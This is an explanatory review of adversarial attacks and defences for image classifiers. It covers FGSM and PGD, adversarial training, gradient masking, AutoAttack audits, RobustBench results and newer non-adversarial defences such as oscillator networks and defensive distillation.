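# Non-adversarial defences and adversarial training: why they fall short alone, and what they add in combination

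## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and how defences are tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a well-known case. Shifting a photograph's pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record made GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, change its answer, although a person sees no difference between the two pictures.

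Adversarial training is the defence with the best record against adversarial examples. The trainer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right answers on the attacked inputs. This is slow and somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Researchers have therefore proposed many methods that skip the attack and need less computation. These methods smooth the model's outputs, penalise its gradients, limit its sensitivity, vary its training data or clean up the input before classification. Estimates of how much protection each method gives alone, and of whether it adds any to an adversarially trained model, depend heavily on how hard the tester tries to break the model.

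### Threat models, norms and accuracy

A claim of robustness is meaningful only if it specifies what the attacker may do, usually in the form of a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as covering the attacker's goal (any wrong answer, or one particular wrong answer), the attacker's knowledge, and the changes the attacker may make. Most work on defences assumes a white-box attacker, who has the network's architecture, its weights and a full description of the defence. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that security should not depend on keeping a design secret, because designs leak.

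For images, the attacker's limit, or budget, usually applies to a norm of the perturbation δ, which measures its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes with 3,072 pixel values per image, the most common budget is ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞. This lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half its range, or every value by about 2.3/255. Robustness under one norm carries over only partly to another, so figures for different norms or budgets are not comparable.

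Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers are not bound by either norm, but argue that a model that fails against such small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy is harder to measure because it depends on a search for the worst perturbation. No practical search is exhaustive, so the published number is normally an upper bound that a better attack can lower.

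### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues began from a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. The sum then grows by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, it moves by almost 1, although no single input has moved noticeably. They reasoned that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

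$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The loss L, which training reduces, is large when a network with weights θ gives the correct label y a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction of its sign. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised one network's error rate to 89.4%, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

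The FGSM attack has held up better than the explanation for it, which assumes that networks are locally linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this assumption, reporting that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This nonlinearity is also a reason for attacks to take more than one step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does so. It usually starts at a random point within the budget, takes a small step of size α, returns to the allowed region if the step has left it, and repeats:

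$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, the return to the allowed region. In ℓ∞, this means clipping each pixel value to its allowed range. For example, suppose an image has only three pixel values, 100, 150 and 200, with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. The allowed ranges are 92–108, 142–158 and 192–208. If the attack has reached 107, 147 and 193, and the gradient there is (0.40, −0.10, −0.02), the next step leads to 109, 145 and 191. Each value moves by 2 because the step uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size. The first and third values are now out of range, so projection moves them to the nearest allowed values, giving 108, 145 and 192. The next gradient is computed at that point. With the same signs, FGSM would have moved from the original image to 108, 142 and 192 in a single step.

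Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this search in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar loss values. From these experiments, they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that rare, much worse points might exist where gradient methods seldom find them.

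### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as one problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss for fixed weights. The outer minimisation trains the model by choosing weights that keep this highest loss low on average over the data. If the resulting loss were near zero, no permitted perturbation would fool the model. In practice PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the trained network has no such guarantee.

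In each training iteration with their CIFAR-10 settings, the trainer draws a batch of images and adds a random perturbation within ε = 8 to each. PGD then takes seven steps of size 2 with the network's weights frozen. The trainer computes the loss on the resulting images with their correct labels, and updates the weights once to reduce it. For the next batch, PGD attacks the updated network. Danskin's theorem justifies taking the weight gradient at the worst-case point. Its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but the adversarial loss fell steadily in the experiments.

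The inner loop makes this computationally intensive. An ordinary iteration needs one forward pass and one backward pass. Each attack step starts where the last one ended, so it needs another pair of passes to compute the gradient at the new point, and the steps cannot run in parallel. K attack steps raise the count from one pair to K + 1, which is eight pairs for the recipe above and four for PGD-3, though measured times also depend on the implementation.

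Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network was 56.1% accurate under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model to 44.04% with a stronger set of attacks. A fall of under two points from the twenty-step figure is a good result for a defence, as the results for other defences will show.

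Comparisons of adversarially trained networks also need to account for the quality of the inner search and the size of the network. Networks trained on FGSM examples at a large budget showed no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training made them accurate classifiers. Larger networks reached a lower adversarial loss.

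### What makes a defence non-adversarial

Training on random noise avoids the search for adversarial perturbations, but it gave almost no protection when Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST. An undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. The same kind of network misclassified 86.2% after training with a random +ε or −ε on each pixel, 90.4% after training with noise drawn evenly from the whole range, and 17.9% after training on FGSM examples. FGSM is a weak test, so the last figure overstates the benefit of adversarial training, but noise training failed even on this test. A random perturbation has, on average, no component along any given direction, including the one that harms the model, so training has to search for that direction.

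A non-adversarial defence is one that does not search for worst-case input perturbations during training. Examples include noise, cropped or blended images, softened labels, limits on the network's weights, and any processing added to an ordinary model at prediction time. A method can compute input gradients and still be non-adversarial. A gradient penalty, for example, measures and reduces the slope of the loss at the training image, but does not follow that slope to find an image with higher loss.

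Some methods fall near the boundary between adversarial training and non-adversarial defences because they search for something other than the image that maximises the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for a small change to the weights that raises the loss, and trains the network to tolerate it. It leaves the images unchanged, so it counts as non-adversarial. Adversarial weight perturbation runs a similar search over weights, usually on top of ordinary adversarial training, and is then a case of stacking. Local linearity regularisation is harder to classify. Like PGD, it searches the permitted region around each image, but it looks for the point where the loss departs furthest from a linear approximation rather than the point where the loss is highest. Since it still needs an inner loop over inputs, its successes are poor evidence that a model can do without one.

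### Gradient masking

When PGD fails against a model, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or there may be many that the gradient does not lead to. The second case is called gradient masking. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) uses the term and describes a way around the problem, which is to build adversarial examples on a substitute model with informative gradients and then use them on the defended model. In one test, these examples fooled the defended model up to 71.25% of the time.

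Masking can arise simply from the scale of a classifier's scores. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one scores 5 higher. The other class then has a probability of about 0.7%, and the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is small but usable. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes no decisions, but the gap becomes 500 and the other class's probability falls to around 10⁻²¹⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that probability to zero, so the gradient also becomes zero and PGD can't use it to find an attack. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model of this type, with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% against a PGD variant using the cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% against their full set of attacks.

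*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three more elaborate causes: operations with no usable derivative, randomness at prediction time, and computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Its audit found masking by design in seven of nine published defences. Training can also produce masking unintentionally. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that training against a one-step attack has a degenerate solution, in which the network changes so that the attack produces harmless images while damaging ones remain close by.

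Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms.

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one, although the iterative attack should be stronger.
- An attack without access to the gradients beats one that has it.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. It should always succeed, if only by turning the picture into one of another class.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed.
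- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

Each of these signs shows that the attack is working badly, so the measured robust accuracy is too high. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not catch every case, so an attack that shows none of these signs may still be working badly.

### AutoAttack, and why it is not enough

Many inflated robustness results came from attacks with a badly chosen step size or loss. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that testers don't make these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as failing on an image if any attack succeeds.

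Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. The step size starts at 2ε and halves when progress stalls, and the search then resumes from the best point so far. The first version raises the cross-entropy loss. The second uses the difference of logits ratio, which divides the lead of the correct class over a rival by a gap between other high scores. Multiplying every score by 100 does not change this ratio, so the trick above no longer works. This version targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them. The third attack, FAB, also takes nine target classes, but looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary into each. Each run of these three attacks lasts 100 iterations. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and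 stops after 5,000 queries to the model.

The benefit of combining AutoAttack's four attacks shows on a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, which sets all but the k largest outputs of each layer to zero, so tiny changes to the input make the network's output jump. Its clean accuracy was 79.28% and its reported robust accuracy was 52.4%. FAB found no adversarial examples. The two Auto-PGD versions reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. Square Attack doing better than the gradient-based attacks is a typical symptom of gradient masking. Together, the four attacks reduced accuracy to 18.50%. Across 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test.

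Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test. Its attacks are fixed, so a new defence can make them fail in a new way. For randomised defences, they already had to average the gradient over 20 computations and drop FAB. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence. If a preprocessing step has no derivative, the attacker can run it as normal on the forward pass and treat it as the identity on the backward pass, which works when the step changes the image only a little. If the defence contains a detector, the attack must also evade it.

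Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, show how much skill adaptive evaluation takes. They studied thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had come with some adaptive evaluation, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. A common fault in the original evaluations was reusing an attack designed for an earlier defence. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that the design of adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still gives a stated threat model and adaptive attacks as best practice.

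### Two fair comparisons

Evaluators should compare a non-adversarial defence used alone with an adversarially trained model that has the same architecture, norm and perturbation budget. Beating an undefended network shows little, since many of those fall to 0% accuracy under attack. The architectures should match because larger networks gain robustness from their size, so a defence that needs little compute could otherwise seem to rival adversarial training only because it was tested on a larger network. Evaluators should test each model with the strongest attack that can be devised for it, even if the attacks differ. Carlini and colleagues add that the comparison should list earlier defences at their corrected accuracy, so a defence first reported at 99% but reduced to 80% by a later attack is listed at 80%. The comparison should also include clean accuracy, since some users would accept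 weaker protection to keep more of it.

The baseline for a defence stacked on adversarial training is adversarial training alone, and comparing the combination only with the added defence can mislead. ME-Net, a defence that randomly drops pixels and reconstructs the image, had reported robust accuracies of 40.8% alone and 52.8% with adversarial training. Croce and Hein measured 18.2% and 26.3%. The combination beats ME-Net alone, but Mądry and colleagues' model, which uses only adversarial training, keeps 44.04% at the same perturbation budget. The networks differ, so the size of the gap is not a precise measure of ME-Net's effect, but Tramèr and colleagues also found that many combined defences are less robust than adversarial training alone. They attribute this to the inner search for adversarial examples during training. If the added component blocks that search, the network is never trained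 on the examples it most needs to learn from.

The baseline must also be good. In Croce and Hein's tests, a later adversarially trained model by Rice and colleagues kept 53.42% accuracy at 8/255, over nine points more than the 2017 model. If an added regulariser gains five points over the older recipe but nothing over the newer one, it has only made up for poor tuning. The two models in a stacking test therefore need the same network, data, training length and stopping rule, and equal effort in choosing their settings. These conditions go further than the checklist by Carlini and colleagues, who ask for tests with components removed and an argument that the parts combine usefully. Many published comparisons do not meet these conditions, and a gain of a point or two over an untuned baseline is weak evidence for any method.

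## Audits and benchmarks since 2018: the evidence that adversarial training holds up best

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, and ME-Net's figures show how inaccurate these tests can be, so independent re-tests are better evidence. In an influential re-test, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defence papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They attacked each method using the dataset and perturbation budget from its own paper.

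The new attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients (the audit's term for masking by design) and partly defeated the seventh. The other two papers proposed forms of adversarial training, and no attack reduced either defence's accuracy below the level claimed in its paper.

| Method | How it works | Dataset and budget | Accuracy in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
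| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distance from neighbouring inputs | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards one that a generative model rates as likely | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% |
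| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on one-step examples and on examples made against an earlier network | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet, normalised ℓ2 0.005 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
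| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the nearest one a generator can produce | MNIST, normalised ℓ2 0.005 | 55% |

Only the five CIFAR-10 rows at 0.031 (about 8/255) are directly comparable. In those rows, adversarial training kept 47% accuracy and the best of the other four defences kept 9%. Defense-GAN's 55% overstates how well the idea behind it works. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples that a perfect version would pass through unchanged, which would reduce its accuracy to 0%, but the real system replaces images imperfectly, and this disrupts the attack. Including the local intrinsic dimensionality method is slightly unfair, because it was proposed as a way to characterise adversarial examples, not as a defence.

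Cascade adversarial training held up under audit mainly because the claims made for it were modest. It kept about 15% accuracy at half the usual perturbation budget, where Mądry and colleagues' recipe keeps over 70%. Training on some adversarial examples is evidently not enough. The difference probably comes from the inner search for adversarial examples, which in Mądry and colleagues' recipe takes several steps against the current network.

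### How defences obfuscate gradients

Athalye and colleagues name three kinds of masking by design: shattered gradients, stochastic gradients, and vanishing or exploding gradients. Each needs its own countermeasure.

A gradient is shattered when it doesn't exist or is wrong, as happens with thermometer encoding. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the derivative is zero. At 0.7 a digit flips, so the derivative doesn't exist at that point. The paper proposing the defence reported 50% accuracy against its own gradient attack, designed for such codes. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth ramp on the backward pass only, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation. Their attack cut accuracy to 1% at half the perturbation budget and to 0% at the full budget.

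Random resizing and padding produces stochastic gradients. It enlarges an image 299 pixels wide to a random width of up to 330, then pads it with zeros to 331. An attack computed from the gradient for one size and position may fail on the next random draw. The paper that proposed the defence reported 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack, counting only images the network had originally classified correctly. It dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran one by optimising over the whole distribution of random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EoT). Accuracy fell to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

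PixelDefend causes vanishing or exploding gradients. It repairs an image with a generative model, feeding each result into the next step, so an attacker would have to differentiate through every step. The PixelDefend paper claims 46% accuracy and describes an attack on the whole system as impractical. Athalye and colleagues again substituted a simpler function on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 9%. They also describe a second attack, which searches only among images that the repair step would leave unchanged and so avoids differentiating through it.

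The audit also produced two early results on stacking defences. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but the audit's attack reduced it to 30%, well below adversarial training alone. The network had trained against the weaker special attack, which did not prepare it for the better one. Results in the defence's own paper had already suggested a problem, because adversarial examples copied from another model cut accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%. PixelDefend did no harm to an adversarially trained classifier but added no robustness.

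### The re-evaluations of 2020

Testing habits improved quickly after this. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences published with an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Even so, most of the thirteen defences they attacked were no more robust than a baseline model without the defence. They contacted the teams behind the defences, and all but one acknowledged that the attacks worked. The remaining team did not respond.

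All thirteen defences failed, but this is not an estimate of how often published defences fail, because Tramèr and colleagues picked one defence for each distinct idea instead of drawing a random sample. They fixed the list before they knew the results, so they could not have selected the defences that proved easiest to break. They also say that some versions of these techniques may yet improve robustness. Some of the defences, including k-Winners-Take-All, ME-Net and a method called asymmetrical adversarial training, failed despite using adversarial training because the attack used in training was too weak.

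Croce and Hein tested far more models with AutoAttack, over 50 from 35 papers. For 13 of the 49 deterministic models, accuracy fell more than ten points below the published figure. Their results can be roughly grouped by whether the defence uses adversarial training. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, at 8/255 except where the table gives another budget.

| Defence | Adversarial training | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
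|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement for the usual cross-entropy loss | No | 31.4% | 0.00% |
| The same replacement | Yes | 55.0% | 43.48% |
| Ensemble of deliberately diverse networks, ε = 0.02 | No | 30.4% | 0.00% |
| The same kind of ensemble, ε = 0.02 | Yes | 34.0% | 1.02% |
| JEM, a classifier that also models which images are likely | No | 47.6% | 9.92% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | Yes, altered search | 66.9% | 26.93% |
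| Feature scattering | Yes, altered search | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial training with extra data (Carmon and colleagues) | Yes | 62.5% | 59.53% |

Croce and Hein do not mark which network in each of the first two pairs had adversarial training, but the lower clean accuracy of the more robust one makes it fairly clear. In the pair trained with the replacement loss, the more robust network has a clean accuracy of 80.89% and the other 93.52%. This pair is the most instructive in the table, although its two networks differ in depth. The network without adversarial training kept 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 0.00% when the attack used the difference of logits ratio loss. A tester who ran only the first attack would have rated it among the most robust networks known.

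The bottom three rows of the table don't fit a simple rule. Bilateral adversarial training and feature scattering change the inner search for adversarial examples, and their published accuracies were 40 and 24 points too high, respectively. They still kept more accuracy under attack than the defences in the table without adversarial training. The models that did best stayed closer to Mądry and colleagues' recipe and improved it with extra data, pre-training or better training schedules. The 2020 evidence suggests that the thoroughness of the search during training predicts robustness better than whether a paper calls its method adversarial training.

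MNIST was an exception. The most robust model there was trained for provable guarantees, by calculating an upper bound on the worst possible loss and reducing it. At a budget of 0.3, it kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a proof that accuracy could not fall below 93.32%. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model kept 88.50%. Croce and Hein add that provable methods were not yet competitive on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset, at large budgets.

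### RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench turned this kind of re-evaluation into a standing leaderboard. In July 2026 it listed 186 robust models on four tracks, each a combination of dataset, norm and budget (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*).

| Track | Models | Mean clean / robust accuracy | Most robust model, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% / 53.44% | 93.6% / 75.28% |
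| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% / 76.36% | 95.51% / 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% / 32.12% | 75.13% / 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% / 46.69% | 78.80% / 62.12% |

CIFAR-100 has small photographs like CIFAR-10's but in a hundred classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes. On the main CIFAR-10 track, the best robust accuracy has risen from 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model, through 59.53% in Croce and Hein's study, to 75.28%. The best model therefore still misclassifies nearly a quarter of the test images under attacks within the track's attack budget. MeanSparse, a filter added to a network after adversarial training, leads all four tracks.

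Bunzel describes the whole collection as adversarially trained. This is slightly too broad, since the leaderboard also lists a model trained with a curvature penalty instead, but most of the models, including all the top-ranked ones, are adversarially trained. The newest model Bunzel found dates from 2024, so progress on the leaderboard seems to have slowed or moved elsewhere.

### The price in clean accuracy

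Robustness papers normally report a model's clean accuracy, but not what the same network would have reached under ordinary training. Bunzel measures the difference by subtracting an ordinary model's accuracy from the robust model's. The result depends heavily on which ordinary model is the reference.

Robust models are less accurate on ordinary images than the best ordinary classifier for each dataset, by an average of 12.01 points on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, 7.71 on CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, 29.47 on CIFAR-100 and 17.88 on ImageNet. These gaps combine the effect of adversarial training with differences in architecture. In a fairer comparison, with ordinary models of the same architecture, the average gaps are 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, 3.50 on CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, 17.47 on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet. On the main CIFAR-10 track, this means a robust model makes roughly 12 or 13 errors per hundred ordinary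 images, while the same network trained ordinarily would make about 5.

Even the matched figures are approximate, because for 94 models Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used that of a related one. For WideResNet-70-16, for example, Bunzel used the 95.34% of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. Restricting the comparison to exact matches gives gaps of 7.92, 4.04, 13.96 and 8.52 points in the same order, so the substitutions matter mostly on CIFAR-100, where only ten exact matches remain. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ track also used additional training data. Such data can raise clean accuracy as well as robustness, so adversarial training may reduce clean accuracy by more than the matched gap suggests.

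The better models lose less clean accuracy. The ten most robust on the main CIFAR-10 track average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier. Only two of the matched models beat their ordinary counterparts, by 0.40 and 0.39 points. Choosing another defence to keep clean accuracy can therefore bring a real benefit, but the audits show that many such defences kept it by providing almost no protection.

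### Weak points in the evidence

RobustBench accepts only models that have generally non-zero input gradients, make the same prediction each time they see the same input, and run no optimisation loop while predicting. These rules exclude randomised defences and many purification methods, so the leaderboard is not evidence that adversarial training outperforms them.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who introduced *RobustBench* in 2021, reply that a standard attack gives reliable results only under such restrictions. They add that most defences that break the restrictions make gradient attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. The 2018 audit supports them. Apart from the local intrinsic dimensionality detector, every method with obfuscated gradients would have broken at least one restriction, and none of these methods kept accuracy above 9% on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.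 Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised configurations outside the leaderboard, and accuracy fell by more than ten points in seven of them. These results justify suspicion of excluded defences, but they cannot show whether a new one is robust.

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts against k-Winners-Take-All, it alone reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, compared with 18.50% under AutoAttack. Some leaderboard entries may therefore be ranked too high. But such errors are most likely where gradients are uninformative, so a stronger standard attack would probably lower the measured robustness of other defences more than that of adversarial training.

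Unequal research effort is harder to correct for. Bunzel calls adversarial training the most widely studied and benchmarked family of defences. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) cite one CIFAR-10 model whose training took 1.43 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and describe a training pipeline with 300 million distinct images. No non-adversarial method in these comparisons has had comparable resources, so the gap between 75.28% and a rival's score is partly due to that difference.

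However, effort does not explain the earlier results. In 2018, Mądry and colleagues' method came from one of nine new conference papers, and it kept 47% accuracy under attack while others with similar resources kept almost none. Similarly, one team's replacement loss failed completely on its own but kept 43.48% when combined with adversarial training. More investment might close a gap of ten or twenty points for a method that already has some robustness, but it is less likely to make a method robust if it starts at zero.

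### A 2026 challenger: oscillatory predictive learning

In September 2026, Habibi and colleagues claimed that their method, oscillatory predictive learning, matched the leading defences without adversarial training or purification. It combines an unusual network with a particular kind of pre-training.

The network comes from Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, who replaced ordinary neurons with coupled oscillators. Their starting point was the Kuramoto model from physics, in which each oscillator has a phase, or angle, θ:

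$$\dot{\theta}_i = \omega_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\,\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$$

The left side is the speed at which oscillator i turns. The oscillator has a natural speed ωᵢ, and every other oscillator j acts on it with strength Jᵢⱼ. A positive Jᵢⱼ draws the two phases together and a negative Jᵢⱼ drives them apart. Miyato and colleagues generalised each angle to an arrow of length one in N dimensions. At each step the network nudges every arrow according to the input and the other arrows, then rescales it to length one. The following layer receives only the arrows' relative directions. The hope is that when a perturbation disturbs a few oscillators, their neighbours will pull them back into alignment.

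Habibi and colleagues pre-trained such a network without labels by having it predict one altered view of an image from another, then trained it with labels in the usual way. Each stage lasted 400 passes through the data, and neither used adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, they report 86.81% clean accuracy and 76.63% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, with the robust figure averaged over five training runs. On CIFAR-100, they report 50.44% robust accuracy under the same limit. They used a single graphics processor and estimate that training took 358 times less computation than for the large adversarially trained model above.

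Both robust accuracies are higher than the best on RobustBench, but they come from an easier test. The oscillators start in random positions, so Habibi and colleagues used AutoAttack's version for randomised models, with EoT over 20 draws. That version runs two Auto-PGD attacks and omits FAB and Square Attack. When they ran Square Attack separately, accuracy was 81.81%. They found this reassuring, since an attack that doesn't use gradients should do worse than one that does.

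In another test, however, Habibi and colleagues made adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50, without using the defended model, and these reduced the defended model's accuracy to 70.59%. AutoAttack had therefore missed adversarial examples within the budget for about six in every hundred test images. This is one of the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed, and the same pattern revealed the masking in thermometer encoding. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that their main figure is not a worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it. Accuracy under their PGD attack was also still falling when the attack stopped, from 76.51% after 50 steps to 76.10% after 100.

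The ablations, which remove or change one component at a time, suggest that the oscillators matter most. Without the pre-training, the oscillator network scored 64.98%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.17% with the pre-training and 0.31% without it. But the effect is fragile, since changing the oscillators from two dimensions to four raised clean accuracy to 92.06% and cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two-dimensional oscillators are too tightly coupled for a perturbation to move them separately. Masking that works only in two dimensions would also produce these results. Their list of extra runs has two entries with identical settings but robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%, so either the list omits a difference or training is unstable.

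No independent team appears to have re-tested the claim yet. The obvious next step, and an easy one, is to test the version with fixed starting positions, which scored 76.81%, against all four AutoAttack attacks and an attack designed for the oscillators. Until someone does, the published tests support at most 70.59% on CIFAR-10. A non-adversarial defence that really kept that much accuracy under attack would overturn the pattern since 2018, but several defences in the audits looked about as good before anyone else attacked them.

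## Smoothing the outputs: distillation, label smoothing and logit pairing

Some non-adversarial defences change only the scores that a network learns to give each class. Most discourage confident answers, for example by labelling a training photograph as 91% cat instead of 100% cat. The hope is that a network whose scores vary less will react less to a small perturbation. Training this way takes little longer per iteration than ordinary training, and in early tests several of these methods approached or exceeded the robustness of adversarial training. Almost all of that robustness disappeared in independent tests that used longer attacks from more starting points.

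### How the scale of the scores affects an attack

PGD normally climbs the cross-entropy loss. This loss depends on the image only through the logits, so the chain rule splits its gradient into one term per class:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

Here z_k is the logit of class k, p_k is its predicted probability, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose there are two classes and the correct class's logit is larger by 10. The wrong class has a probability of about 0.000045, so the two factors p_k − y_k are about −0.000045 and +0.000045. The image gradient is tiny, but PGD uses only its signs and still takes full steps in the right direction. Multiplying every logit by 100 increases the gap to 1,000, and both factors round to zero. PGD then never leaves its starting point, although the decision boundary has not moved.

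*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows how to do this on purpose. A model is miscalibrated when its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. To miscalibrate an ordinary network, the defender divides its logits by a temperature T at prediction time:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(z_i/T)}$$

A temperature of 0.01 turns a logit gap of 10 into a gap of 1,000. The network still classifies every image the same way, so its real robustness is unchanged, and any rise in measured robust accuracy is an illusion. A white-box attacker can remove the effect by setting T back to 1 or by using a loss computed directly from the logits. A common choice is the Carlini–Wagner loss, which measures how far the correct logit exceeds the largest other logit.

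Temperatures far above 1 can also disrupt an attack. A temperature of 1,000 shrinks the gap of 10 to 0.01. The loss then rises only from 0.688 at the original image to 0.693 at the decision boundary, a slope so slight that rounding may hide it. Apart from rounding, the slight slope does not hinder PGD in the two-class case, because dividing all the logits by the same number does not change the signs of the gradient.

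Training a network to keep its logits small can cause more trouble, because it flattens the loss unevenly. The loss may be nearly flat around the image, with a few small bumps, but rise steeply elsewhere within the perturbation budget. PGD then climbs the nearest bump and stops there.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2016. The trainer first trains one network at a high temperature and records the probabilities q_k that it gives each training image. A second network of the same design then learns to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature, by minimising

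$$L = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k(x;T)$$

The defender predicts with the second network, with T set back to 1. The soft labels show which classes resemble each other, and training on them was supposed to make the second network smoother.

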